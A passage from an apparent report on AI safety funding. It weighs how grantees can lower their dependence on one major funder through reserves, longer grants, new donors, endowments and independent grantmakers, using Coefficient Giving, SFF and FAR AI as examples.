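Reserves are the only protection here that doesn't rely on the funder's promises, but they are expensive. Holding six months' spending for the whole field would have tied up more than $280 million in 2025. Donors who expect very powerful AI within a few years may not want that money left unspent. A reserve makes most sense for a group that would lose its staff quickly and could not easily rehire them.

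A year's notice costs a funder little if it had planned to keep paying anyway, and it would have helped most with an exit like Good Ventures'. Longer grants help more, because staff can take a job knowing how long the money will last. They have become more common at the top of the field. Redwood's grant is for more than $70 million over two years, and the German investor Jan Beckers has committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years. But a funder that has promised money years ahead has less left for new projects.

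### Looking for other donors

Grantees could also spend more on fundraising. FAR AI, which Open Philanthropy had helped through the Inverse Scaling Prize, received commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Having several funders gives it some protection, though a list of donors may not show how much of the money comes from the largest one.

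Fundraising helps the field as a whole only if it brings in new donors. Otherwise, grantees are paying staff to compete for the same money. The July 2026 version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, despite enormous public interest in AI, all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been involved for a long time. Coefficient Giving may be better placed than its grantees to find new donors, and its team for doing so grew from two people to ten in 2025. Donors recruited this way would bring more money into the field, but the same grantmakers would control more of it.

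Cameron Meyer Shorb runs Wild Animal Initiative, which lost Good Ventures' support in 2024. He told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on one funder, and he expected midsize donors to matter a great deal. A group with twenty midsize donors can lose one without closing, but if they all made their money at the same company, it could lose many of them at once.

### Endowments and separate grantmakers

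An endowment would protect grantees if a donor later changed its mind, because the donor would already have given a large sum to an independent organisation and could not take it back. An endowment paying out 5% a year would need about $8.2 billion to permanently replace Coefficient Giving's AI grants at their 2025 level, which is roughly what Coefficient Giving has directed to all causes since 2014. A smaller endowment of $200 million would provide $10 million a year, more than the LTFF gave in any year.

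But as Moskovitz had argued in 2024, the public would still blame him and Tuna for whatever an endowed organisation chose to fund. Habryka agreed that an endowment would not protect their reputation, but thought it would have made the field's funding more diverse. Moskovitz did not rule out returning to the idea in some years if nothing else produced a real variety of funders.

His 2026 gifts through SFF and Lightcone Commons are a cautious step in that direction. Other people, including Habryka, one of his sharpest critics, now evaluate projects for some of his money. But he can stop giving after any round, so grantees get a second opinion on their projects while still depending on the same funder.

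SFF's experience that year also partly supports his worry about blame. In October it withdrew its recommendation of a grant to one researcher over public statements it found objectionable, and said its funders would not pay the rest of the grant. Its chief executive had already admitted that the round had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators, and that some projects the evaluators recommended had gone unfunded. An endowed grantmaker could face the same public anger and make the same mistakes, but its grantees would not also have to worry about the original donor leaving.
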